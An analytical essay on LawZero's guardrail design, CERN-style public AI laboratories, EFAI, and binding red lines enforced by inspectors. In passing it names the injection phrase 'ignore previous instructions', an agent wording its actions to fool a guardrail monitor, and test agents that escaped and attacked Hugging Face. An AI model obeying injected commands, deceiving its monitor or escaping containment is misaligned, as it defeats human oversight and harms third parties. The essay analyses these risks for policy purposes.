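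*AI Safety* therefore recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls, so that one mistake is not enough to cause an accident. A hospital could also have a person review blocked actions, if it can afford to pay for 10,000 reviews a day.

Attackers can also cause errors. The design has some protection against commands hidden in a web page, such as "ignore previous instructions", because the Predictor would treat them as text that somebody wrote, not as orders. But Bengio and colleagues do not cover deliberate attacks in their safety argument, and a clever agent might learn to describe its actions in ways the guardrail misjudges.

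### Could a guardrail make companies less careful?

Better guardrails can encourage companies to use AI agents more, which can increase the total harm. If a guardrail blocked 90 per cent of harmful actions but led a company to give its agents 20 times as much to do, the number of harmful actions would double.

Bengio and his co-authors present the guardrail as a fallback in case society builds powerful agents "in spite of the risks". Companies already sell agents, so withholding a good guardrail would not obviously slow them down. The greater danger is letting a company choose its own threshold and then advertise its product as safe. A regulator or insurer could instead set the threshold and check how many harmful actions get past the guardrail.

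LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "We've won". That is the right attitude for a safety charity, but it will be harder to maintain once staff salaries depend on sales of the product.

### Money, staff and computing power

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first funding round. A Gates Foundation grant helped take the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero had more than 15 researchers at launch and roughly 40 staff in July 2026. Ramadori expected to have about 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

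Donations of that size can pay for theory and small experiments, but not for training a large model from scratch. On 16 September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero up to C$300 million. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing power in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. This should be enough to test the design seriously, although the leading companies spend far more.

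### Independence from markets and governments

In June 2025 LawZero said its non-profit structure would insulate it from "market and government pressures". On its home page, LawZero now mentions only market pressures and thanks "government partners" for their support. The new wording is more accurate, because the two governments have promised several times as much as all the donors had given.

LawZero is not state-run, but governments have their own reasons for funding it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help to build AI "on Canadian terms". In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. That announcement was also about reducing dependence on foreign technology. A minister who wants a national AI industry may push for products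 before the research is ready. The Canadian and German armed forces could also put a good predictor to military use.

LawZero is already talking about products. It has considered working with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to build its methods into Cohere's models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the lab might eventually offer "a totally new model" as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. A non-profit can sell products without betraying its mission, and the income would make it less dependent on ministers. But the companies buying a guardrail would be the ones whose agents it blocks, so they will prefer one that blocks less.

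The board has to manage these pressures and keep LawZero to its public mission, especially if the research succeeds. Bengio worries that whoever controlled a very capable AI could use it as a "tool of domination", even if the AI had no goals and never lied. Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, whose members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

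LawZero's board is in some ways better placed than OpenAI's was in 2023. LawZero's staff have no shares that would lose value if the board delayed a product, and no investor can demand money back. But a laboratory with 300 employees and its own computers would find it hard to refuse the governments that pay for them. The board could make refusal easier by publishing a list of prohibited uses before it has anything to sell, and applying that list to every government, including Canada and Germany.

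## Could governments build civilian AI together, as they built CERN?

Canada and Germany have promised LawZero money, but they don't own it. Some people want governments to go further and set up their own AI laboratory, usually with CERN as the model. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from around the world share accelerators that few countries could afford alone. European governments have funded it for more than seventy years, and its founding treaty rules out military work.

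### How twelve governments founded CERN

After the Second World War, many European physicists moved to the United States, which had the best equipment. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. The following June, at a UNESCO conference in Florence, the American physicist Isidor Rabi introduced a resolution asking UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories. Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952 and chose Geneva as the site in October. Some Genevans feared for Swiss neutrality and forced a referendum in June 1953, which CERN's supporters won by 16,539 votes to 7,332.

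Twelve governments signed the permanent convention that summer, including West Germany, neutral Sweden and communist Yugoslavia. It came into force on 29 September 1954. Article II limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and adds that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". CERN must publish its results or make them generally available. Members contribute in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council.

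### Why the United States helped

According to CERN's own history, it was founded to stop the brain drain to America and to help unite Europe. Admirers sometimes describe it instead as the physicists' escape from the bomb, but some of its founders had done government work. Raoul Dautry, who read out de Broglie's message in Lausanne, ran France's atomic energy commission, and Rabi had worked on wartime radar and advised the US government.

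The historian John Krige argues in *Isidor I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that Rabi's proposal also served American foreign policy. The United States wanted western Europe's science to recover and West Germany to be tied to its new allies, but the Allies still restricted German nuclear research. A shared laboratory with accelerators and no reactors let German physicists return to the field where other countries could observe them, doing work of little use for a bomb. American scientists could read whatever CERN published. The ban on military work was genuine, but governments accepted it partly because it suited their security policies and did not require them to give up any weapons.

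### Which features carry over to AI

CERN's case for sharing costs applies well to AI, because training a leading model is too expensive for a university and a heavy burden for a small country. Public funding would also free a laboratory from shareholders, and an international staff would make it harder for one government to divert the work in secret.

But particle physicists had little to withhold. CERN's 2012 announcement that it had found the Higgs boson revealed no trade secrets and gave no army a weapon. If a public AI laboratory published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, attackers everywhere could use it. CERN's rules on openness and on military work support each other, but an AI laboratory might have to give up some openness to prevent harm.

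CERN also had no commercial competitors. No company wanted to build a giant accelerator, so physicists who needed one had few other places to go. AI researchers can work for companies that pay far more, and those companies buy the same chips a joint government project would need. AI chips also become obsolete faster than accelerators. Chips ordered in 2018 would be useless for a leading model now. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it started up in 2008, and it is still the most powerful accelerator in the world.

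CERN's ban on military work doesn't cover what others do with its results. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. Armed forces have used the web ever since. Few people blame CERN for that, but use by others is one of the main worries about a general-purpose AI model.

### Four proposals called "CERN for AI"

Some proponents want a public developer that could eventually compete with the leading companies. The most detailed plan of this kind is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The proposed laboratory would start by doing research and meeting the economy's immediate needs, but could one day improve on the world's most advanced systems.

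Lewis Ho and colleagues described a safety research centre, the "AI Safety Project", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would give researchers a great deal of compute and access to companies' models, so that they could study how to make AI safe without building competing models. They warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that companies might refuse to hand over their models.

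In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for shared AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres, and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", as EUbusiness reported. Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, describes the call for bids that followed in July 2026 for up to seven sites. It has the support of 18 member states and offers €5 billion from the EU, in the hope of raising more than €30 billion in all. The EU is also paying for smaller machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that the EU's supercomputing body and six countries are buying one for Finland.

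These computers will help European scientists, but they aren't a civilian alternative. Companies can train commercial models on them, and sharing them doesn't give users a common purpose. Science|Business reported that the Commission had also planned an AI research council modelled on CERN. So far it has launched RAISE, which CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes as a distributed network with €107 million. That money is useful for universities but much too little to train leading models.

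The most radical version would merge the leading developers into one secure project. Its best-known proponent is Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very capable AI until he left in October 2024.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

CFG estimates that its proposed laboratory would need €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of this, and the laboratory could earn additional money by licensing its technology and renting out computers. Its budget of €10 to €12 billion a year would be several times CERN's, but less than a tenth of what Microsoft alone expects to invest in 2026.

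CFG recommends a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's main treaty, a legal form the EU already uses to run research programmes with governments and companies. EU governments can create one by regulation, so national parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty. The first members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later at a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology. A board of member countries would make the final decisions. Two boards of independent experts would review whether the work served the mission and how the laboratory scaled up and released its systems.

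Although CFG's proposal is named after CERN, its research structure comes mainly from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Programme directors would have wide freedom to hire, give grants and end projects that failed. CFG suggests adopting a check from ARIA, a similar British agency, where new directors spend three months defending their plans to leaders and outside experts.

At least a quarter of the staff spending and compute would go to foundational research, including studying what happens inside a model and designing systems with mathematically proven limits. CFG wants this share guaranteed because money would otherwise shift towards work with quick results. Under CFG's budget, a quarter is at least €7.5 billion over three years, which would pay for far more safety research than LawZero can afford. Not all of the work would count as safety research, though, since making a model more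 reliable also makes it a better product.

The plan departs furthest from CERN on military work. CFG expects some projects to produce dual-use results, for example in cybersecurity. Permanent staff would do that work in secure premises, with very little outside collaboration. This is a sensible way to protect dangerous knowledge, but it manages dual-use research instead of excluding it. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* also mentions that defence systems would benefit from more reliable AI.

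### Brundage's single civilian project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"* (2024), Brundage proposed that companies and countries pool their resources in one very secure project to develop AI for civilian rather than military purposes. His proposal has much less institutional detail than CFG's blueprint. Its main attraction is that developers working together would have less reason to cut corners to beat each other.

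The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much it might matter which developers join. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.4, 1.3 and 0.6, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it can take precautions of only 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the top two merge and still have a capability of 1.4, their lead grows to 0.8 and the chance falls to 20 per cent. But if the leader merges with the weakest developer instead, the lead is still 0.1 and the chance of disaster remains 90 per cent.

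The project would have to include its closest competitors, some of which are Chinese. Merging only American companies might make the race more hostile, because China could reasonably suspect a military programme. Inviting Chinese developers would mean sharing technology that American chip controls are meant to keep from them. Either way, members would need to check that nobody was secretly building a rival. Others propose an inspection agency to do that checking, instead of a joint project.

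A merger could make theft less likely. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen this year, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. A single project would face a lower risk even if much greater efforts by spies raised its chance of theft to 30 per cent. But a successful thief would find all five companies' best work in one place.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), thought a single project could either ease or worsen racing and security problems. ("AGI" means AI that can do most things people can.) They worried more about concentrated power. When several companies are developing AGI, an engineer who objects can move to a competitor, and a government that one company refuses has to persuade another. A single project removes both checks, and whoever controlled it might have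 more power than any elected government should.

Ownership is another obstacle. Governments could hardly afford to buy companies as valuable as Anthropic, and shareholders won't give them away. Governments would have to force a merger by law or promise investors a share of the profits, and sharing profits would bring back the commercial pressure that the project was supposed to remove. None of this seems likely unless a serious accident happens first.

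### The European Future AI Initiative

Governments have now founded something closer to the smaller, European idea. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the announcement from the French president's office, EFAI will be a non-profit research laboratory that practises open science. It is meant for projects that take too long for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities.

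EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the supermarket chain Lidl's owner, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million processor-hours a year on public supercomputers. Paperjam's *IA* reports that each country's exact commitment is still undecided. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

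A hundred million processor-hours a year would keep about 11,400 processors running day and night. CFG noted in early 2025 that companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a year's allowance is about seven times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That is plenty for testing new ideas, but by 2027 it won't be enough to keep up with the largest companies.

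EFAI may not need to keep up, because its founders want it to look beyond large language models. Hiring researchers could be a bigger problem. Matching just one of the offers that Meta reportedly made to a few researchers in 2025 would use up about half of EFAI's private funding for a year. Some people will accept lower pay, as they do at LawZero, to work openly in Europe on something new, but EFAI will depend heavily on finding them.

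EFAI doesn't yet have the legal status that would make a ban on military work binding. It is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that member states jointly set up with the Commission's approval, and the Commission has promised to speed this up. A clause like CERN's would naturally belong in its statutes. The reasons the Élysée puts first are industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, democratic resilience and technological sovereignty. A civilian laboratory could pursue all of these, but they include neither AI safety nor a ban on military work.

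### Apertus, a Swiss public model

Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a usable language model. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They published the weights, the code, the training methods and a description of the data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages.

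The developers also tried to address objections to how companies collect data. They left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them, including copies of pages saved before the owners asked. They also filtered out some personal data. By a common rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token, training Apertus took about 6.3 trillion trillion operations, less than a third of GPT-4's total.

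Apertus is far behind the leading models, and its developers did not set out to match them. A Swiss hospital or court that wants to run a model on its own computers, and to know what went into it, may not need the best one. But anyone, including an army, can download Apertus. The risk is small for a model with its abilities, but would be much larger for one that could break into computers.

### Treaties take years

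CERN's treaty came into force almost five years after de Broglie's proposal, and the laboratory's first accelerator started running in 1957. This was quick for international science. Seven partners, including the EU, the United States, China and Russia, signed the agreement for the fusion reactor ITER in 2006, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research operations until 2034. AI can change a great deal in even five years. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before EFAI's launch.

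EFAI and CFG both avoid part of the delay by using EU law instead of a new treaty, but they still have to negotiate money, sites and rules with several governments. France and Germany had planned to launch a Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI appears to have grown out of it, and if so, the launch came at least eight months late. CFG had advised the founders not to require consensus for decisions, since one reluctant government could then hold up the rest.

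Delay matters most for a laboratory that has to compete. If EFAI wants to sell the best chatbot in Europe, a year's delay could make it fail, but research into how to verify what a model is doing will still be useful a year later. This is a good reason for a public laboratory to choose long-term problems that companies neglect.

### When industrial policy comes first

When governments set up laboratories, they want jobs, tax revenue and companies of their own as well as a safer world. Europe gained a further reason to want its own AI in June 2026, when an American order cut European customers off from two of Anthropic's models overnight. A government that depends on foreign AI for its hospitals and tax offices is right to worry about losing access this way.

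But independence and safety can conflict, because a laboratory that helps Europe catch up also adds a competitor to an already dangerous race. In the week of EFAI's launch, Emmanuel Macron told a Paris conference of European political and business leaders that Europe had to accelerate and "can win this race", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. EFAI's founders also hope it will produce start-ups, which ministers can count far more easily than prevented accidents.

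Its private partners also have commercial interests. AMD sells AI chips and Schwarz Digits sells cloud computing, so both gain when Europe uses more AI. But at an assumed price of €2 an hour, the public computing would be worth €200 million a year, more than the €160 million from the private partners, so governments can insist on safety. They could reserve a quarter of the budget for it, the share CFG proposes for foundational research, which would be harder to cut quietly than a promise in a speech.

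### Open science and secret weights

EFAI's commitment to open science will be easy to keep while its models have modest capabilities. If one of them turned out to be very good at hacking or designing pathogens, EFAI's managers would have to choose between that commitment and public safety. They should decide in advance who can keep a result secret and for how long.

A public laboratory that kept everything secret would give voters less information about AI than some companies do. It could instead withhold only dangerous weights and methods, let outside inspectors from several countries examine them, and publish its safety tests, accidents and spending. That would make it less open than CERN but more open than any leading company is now.

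### Governments' own armies

A project run by civilians can still serve military purposes. In 1946 Congress took nuclear weapons away from the army and put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of them. Under the commission, the American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 30,000 by 1965. Galileo, the EU's satellite-navigation system, is a milder case. The EU promoted it as a civilian system under civilian control, but armed forces can use its encrypted service for governments.

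European AI is already under pressure to serve military purposes. Its supporters have pledged €150 billion in private investment, and the pledge includes a satellite project by Loft Orbital and the defence company Helsing. Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe* reports that the satellites are meant to identify military equipment and make military operations ten times faster. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has mostly limited its funding to civilian applications, but the Commission has proposed allowing dual-use projects under its successor from 2028. With Russia at war in Ukraine, many voters would support the change, and helping a democracy defend itself can be justified.

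CERN's founders lost little by giving up military work because they had chosen physics with little military use, whereas the seven countries behind EFAI would give up something their armies might badly want. If they copied CERN's sentence ruling out military work into EFAI's statutes, the laboratory could not accept contracts from defence ministries or adapt its models for targeting, and researchers who object to such work could join with a clear conscience. The same governments could still download whatever EFAI publishes and pay someone else to adapt it for military use.

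## Is building a separate civilian lab better than restraining the existing ones?

The governments behind EFAI could have put the same money and effort into restraining existing companies. A civilian laboratory does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous model or selling it to an army. Its supporters therefore have to show that it helps in some other way, and that it helps more than putting the same effort into laws and inspections would.

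### What a separate laboratory could add

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero partly to prove that a safer design works. A company can now say that its agents are as safe as current methods allow. That claim would be harder to defend if a non-profit had a better method running. But companies might ignore a safer design that costs more or does less. A regulator could require them to use it, but then the laboratory's benefit would depend on the legal restraint it was supposed to replace.

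Another argument is that companies leave some research undone because it earns them nothing. IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of essays from an American think tank, warns of risks that "industry isn't sufficiently incentivized to solve". For example, a company gains little from inventing a way for foreign inspectors to check what it is training. But the essays describe separate projects, and a funder could pay universities to do many of them. A new laboratory makes more sense when the work needs a large shared computer and a team that stays together for years, both of which universities struggle to provide. Canada's industry department, ISED, reports that public institutes face rising computing costs and competition for talent.

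Governments also need advisers who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that sell them. Advisers who had trained large models at a civilian laboratory would be harder to mislead about what a company could have tested or prevented. Britain's AI Security Institute has acquired much of this expertise by testing other developers' models instead of building its own, but it relies largely on companies' willingness to share unreleased models. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has pointed out that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI.

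A public laboratory could also be a fallback if the companies fail or a foreign government cuts off access to them. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki quote former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad". In Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), Joshua Tan and three co-authors propose an international public-private laboratory modelled on Airbus, which European governments created because no single European company could compete with Boeing.

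Airbus took more than thirty years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. Open-weight models are a cheaper fallback, since the best ones trail closed models by only about four months and nobody can withdraw a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. Neither a separate lab nor open-weight models would end the dependence on foreign hardware. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that the chips in Europe's planned data centres will still be American.

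Finally, a civilian laboratory gives work to people who refuse to build AI for armies or for profit. Jonathan Glover argued that a scientist who turns down a weapons job can do something more useful instead, but this assumes that a suitable job exists. AI researchers with these objections have few potential employers with enough compute for ambitious experiments. A laboratory like LawZero helps these researchers, but it will hardly slow the companies down, since they can replace the 100 or so people it hopes to employ.

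### What could go wrong

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes a disaster more likely. European officials often describe public AI as a way to catch up, and Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports an EU envoy's deadline. EFAI is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, which would leave it about five to fourteen months before that deadline.

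A civilian lab that is far behind the leading companies and has nothing to sell gives them little reason to hurry. It could still speed up the race by publishing methods that help the second-place company catch up with the first. The objection that a new lab would speed up the race is therefore much stronger against a public developer of frontier models than against a lab that builds guardrails.

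Lewis Ho and colleagues worried that an international safety project would draw safety researchers away from the companies. Suppose a new laboratory hires 100 people, including 30 from companies' safety teams, and the companies find equally good replacements for 20 of the 30. The public gains a laboratory of 100 people at the loss of ten safety researchers inside the companies. That looks like a good exchange, unless those ten were the ones whose managers listened when they asked to delay a release, since nobody outside a company has that influence without a law.

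Other people can turn a civilian laboratory's results into weapons. Bengio and his co-authors accept that someone could turn their predictor into a military agent. The best reply is that armies can already buy more capable models from companies, so a laboratory behind the frontier adds little to what they can do. That reply becomes less convincing as the laboratory improves, and it fails if the laboratory invents something no company sells.

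Campaigners for binding limits object that governments may use a new laboratory as an excuse not to pass a law, because opening a laboratory is popular and restricting powerful companies makes enemies. Many people want both the laboratory and the limits. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls advocating both in a TED talk. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2025) announced an appeal for binding limits with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Bengio, who signed it three months after launching LawZero.

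Campaigners can support both a civilian lab and restraints on existing labs more easily than a minister can get both through a parliament. Still, there is little evidence so far that governments build labs instead of passing laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, long before it had a lab. In November 2025, before EFAI existed, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main rules to make life easier for businesses.

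### Budgets in euros a year

Critics also say that civilian projects have too little money to matter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or €73 billion a year at that rate and $1.14 to the euro. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including it would raise the yearly total to about €82 billion. Anthropic's costs were nearly as high, since it had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

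The civilian figures depend on some assumptions. For EFAI, the table spreads the initial €1 billion over five years and adds 100 million processor-hours a year at €2 each. For LawZero, it assumes that the Canadian and German governments pay the full C$300 million over five years.

| | Euros a year | Share of OpenAI's costs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 73 billion | 100% |
| Anthropic | 62 billion | 84% |
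| CFG's proposed "CERN for AI" | 10–12 billion | about 15% |
| EFAI | 0.4 billion | 0.5% |
| LawZero | 0.04 billion | 0.05% |

OpenAI spends as much in two days as EFAI will in a year, and as much in five hours as LawZero will in a year. The gap in research spending is smaller, because OpenAI also pays for answering its users' questions and selling to businesses. But even if only a fifth of its spending went to research, that would be about 37 times EFAI's whole budget.

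After a summit in Dublin in November, Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion to catch up in AI, covering computing power, its own top models and related investments, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). She expected the money to come from private investors as well as the EU budget. Twelve days later, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a plan to invest a tenth of that sum in AI and quantum computing combined.

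Public money can also go to the wrong projects. Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) warns of "AI-washing", in which applicants promise innovation and deliver little, as happened with earlier EU schemes. A larger budget would make this worse unless the funder was willing to stop failing projects.

### Which aims need a frontier model

Independence from foreign AI requires a model close to the best, at least for tasks where a weaker one isn't good enough. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of experts in a personal capacity, mostly recommends guaranteed access to foreign frontier models instead, because a successful European project would cost far more. But the guarantee would have to hold even if the United States issued another order like the one of June 2026.

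Evaluators need access to frontier models but not the ability to build them. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report without having a competing model of its own. Evaluators most need permission, so a law requiring companies to admit them might achieve more than a large grant.

Theoretical work costs even less. LawZero's researchers wrote their safety argument without training a large model. Experiments on how a model represents facts or detects tampering can use open-weight models that fit on a few chips.

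A guardrail doesn't have to be as capable as the agent it monitors, but it can't be much less capable. A small model can detect that an agent is trying to open a forbidden file, but it may miss a back door hidden in 10,000 lines of code. LawZero could keep up fairly cheaply by adapting new open-weight models as they appear. It also accepts help from industry, and in July 2026 it announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). The gift saves public money, but Nvidia earns more when everyone builds bigger models.

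A new design such as Scientist AI needs a larger test, though not one at frontier scale. The laboratory could train the new design and an ordinary model at three sizes, each with ten times the compute of the last. If the new design needed 1.5 times as much compute as the ordinary one to reach the same score at every size, companies could estimate the cost of switching. If that ratio rose from 1.5 at the smallest size to 3 at the next and 6 at the largest, few companies would adopt the design willingly. These tests would cost a small fraction of what a leading model costs, but they would not show whether some dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, so somebody would have to repeat the safety tests at full size before relying on the result.

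Most of the safety aims are therefore affordable on budgets like LawZero's and EFAI's. The very large sums are mainly for industrial independence.

### Binding limits first, then inspectors

The rival strategy starts with a short international list of "red lines", things that no developer may do. Candidates include releasing a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons and letting AI systems improve themselves without human control. Each government would write the list into its own law, with penalties, and an international agency would check that countries and companies complied. The appeal that Bengio signed asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

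Supporters of restraining the existing labs think governments can build on promises the companies have already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Governments could start with those thresholds, stop the companies from changing them and penalize any company that crosses them.

The usual model for the agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreements, a country declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then count it, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples. They look for discrepancies as small as eight kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. Watson's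 *IAEA AI model has already failed* recounts that OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" for AI in 2023. Sam Altman has repeated the idea since.

Inspectors could account for computation in much the same way. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. In 30 days the chips can perform about 100 trillion trillion operations, roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the company's records cover only half of that, the inspectors should ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

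Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, agrees that the IAEA gives the world confidence about nuclear material but does not consider it a good model for regulating AI. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* objects that AI is intangible and that private companies dominate it. The second objection is weaker because international inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants.

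The intangibility of AI is a serious problem for inspectors, and counting chips solves only part of it. Inspectors who know how much computation took place may not know its purpose, and they can't follow stolen weights to an unregistered computer. Any limit based on computation also goes out of date as capable models come to need less of it. To keep covering models of GPT-4's ability, the agency would have had to cut its threshold by at least three-quarters in 29 months, because gpt-oss-120b outscored GPT-4. Each cut would bring more data centres under inspection.

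Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the IAEA model has already failed. It has had bad failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. But most countries that accepted inspections never built nuclear weapons, a better record than anyone has achieved with voluntary promises about AI. That record might still not be good enough. If a single hidden AI project could cause a catastrophe, an agency that caught nine out of ten would leave the world in great danger.

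An inspection agency can come before the limits it enforces, as it did with nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the treaty that obliged most countries to accept full inspections didn't take effect until 1970. With chemical weapons the ban came first. Governments agreed it in 1993 and opened the inspectorate four years later. In an open letter, cknoll (2026) argues that governments should found an AI agency now because they take about a decade to trust a new institution, while engineers can develop an inspection method much faster. Under this proposal, the agency's first legal duty would be to commission that method.

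An AI agency needs the consent of the United States and China, which is a bigger obstacle than funding. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, about the same as EFAI's in the table, and an AI agency could probably start with less.

### Is enforcement the bottleneck?

People who would rather set red lines for existing labs than build a new one usually assume that enforcement and political will are lacking, and that more research would make little difference. Much of the record supports them. Engineers have known for decades how to disconnect a computer from the internet, yet OpenAI's test agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety policies because of their competitors, and better safety research would not have changed that. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties.

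METR's review of Anthropic suggests that enforcement alone would not be enough. The reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment even though the company had cooperated. A law could force companies to reveal some of the missing evidence, but no developer could comply with a law requiring proof that its model had no hidden aims, because nobody has invented a reliable test for them.

Strict laws can sometimes lead companies to develop technology that doesn't yet exist. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut their cars' main pollutants by about 90 per cent within roughly five years, although no car on sale could meet the standard. Officials postponed the deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. Governments could similarly ban companies from selling the most capable AI agents until someone develops a good test for hidden aims.

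The comparison with cars is limited because anyone can measure exhaust gas, but a regulator who can't measure misalignment might accept a test that only looks convincing. Companies would have a strong incentive to offer such a test, so independent researchers would have to try to break it. Carelessness and most misuse happen when people skip precautions they already understand, so the main need there is better enforcement. Preventing misalignment requires both better enforcement and more knowledge.

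### Combining a laboratory with an inspectorate

Some proposals would build both institutions at once. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge for an international agency to monitor computing and a "CERN for AI" that would run all frontier training in one facility. Only countries that signed a verifiable promise to use computing safely could import large numbers of AI chips. The joint facility would share its models with members under the agency's supervision, so countries would gain something from joining as well as avoiding a penalty.

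Inspectors can stop other projects from undercutting the joint laboratory, and the laboratory gives countries a reason to let the inspectors in. But the plan would rely on the few countries that control chip production, above all the United States, to give up an advantage they now have over everyone else. A ban on chip imports would also do little against a country that already has enough chips.

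*We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* goes further and proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Most other AI research could continue, just as most drug research does even though only a few secure laboratories may handle the deadliest germs. MAGIC would end the race if every government enforced the ban on everyone else. It would also concentrate power even more than the single Western project that worried Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson.

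A smaller combination is more realistic. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, to analyse samples its inspectors collect. An AI inspectorate could have a similar laboratory to develop ways of checking what a data centre has trained without revealing a company's secrets, and to test whether companies could evade them. The laboratory wouldn't need its own frontier model, and it could begin work before any treaty existed. Governments could ask EFAI or LawZero to do the first part of this work.

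### Where the next euro does most good

A safety method helps only if it exists in time and developers use it. Let *p* be the chance that researchers find an adequate method in time, and *q* the chance that developers would then use it, by choice or because the law requires it. The chance of success is *p* × *q*. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | *p* | *q* | Chance of success now | With 5 points more for *p* | With 5 points more for *q* |
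|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good methods, little enforcement | 80% | 10% | 8% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Strict laws, few methods | 10% | 80% | 8% | 12% | 8.5% |

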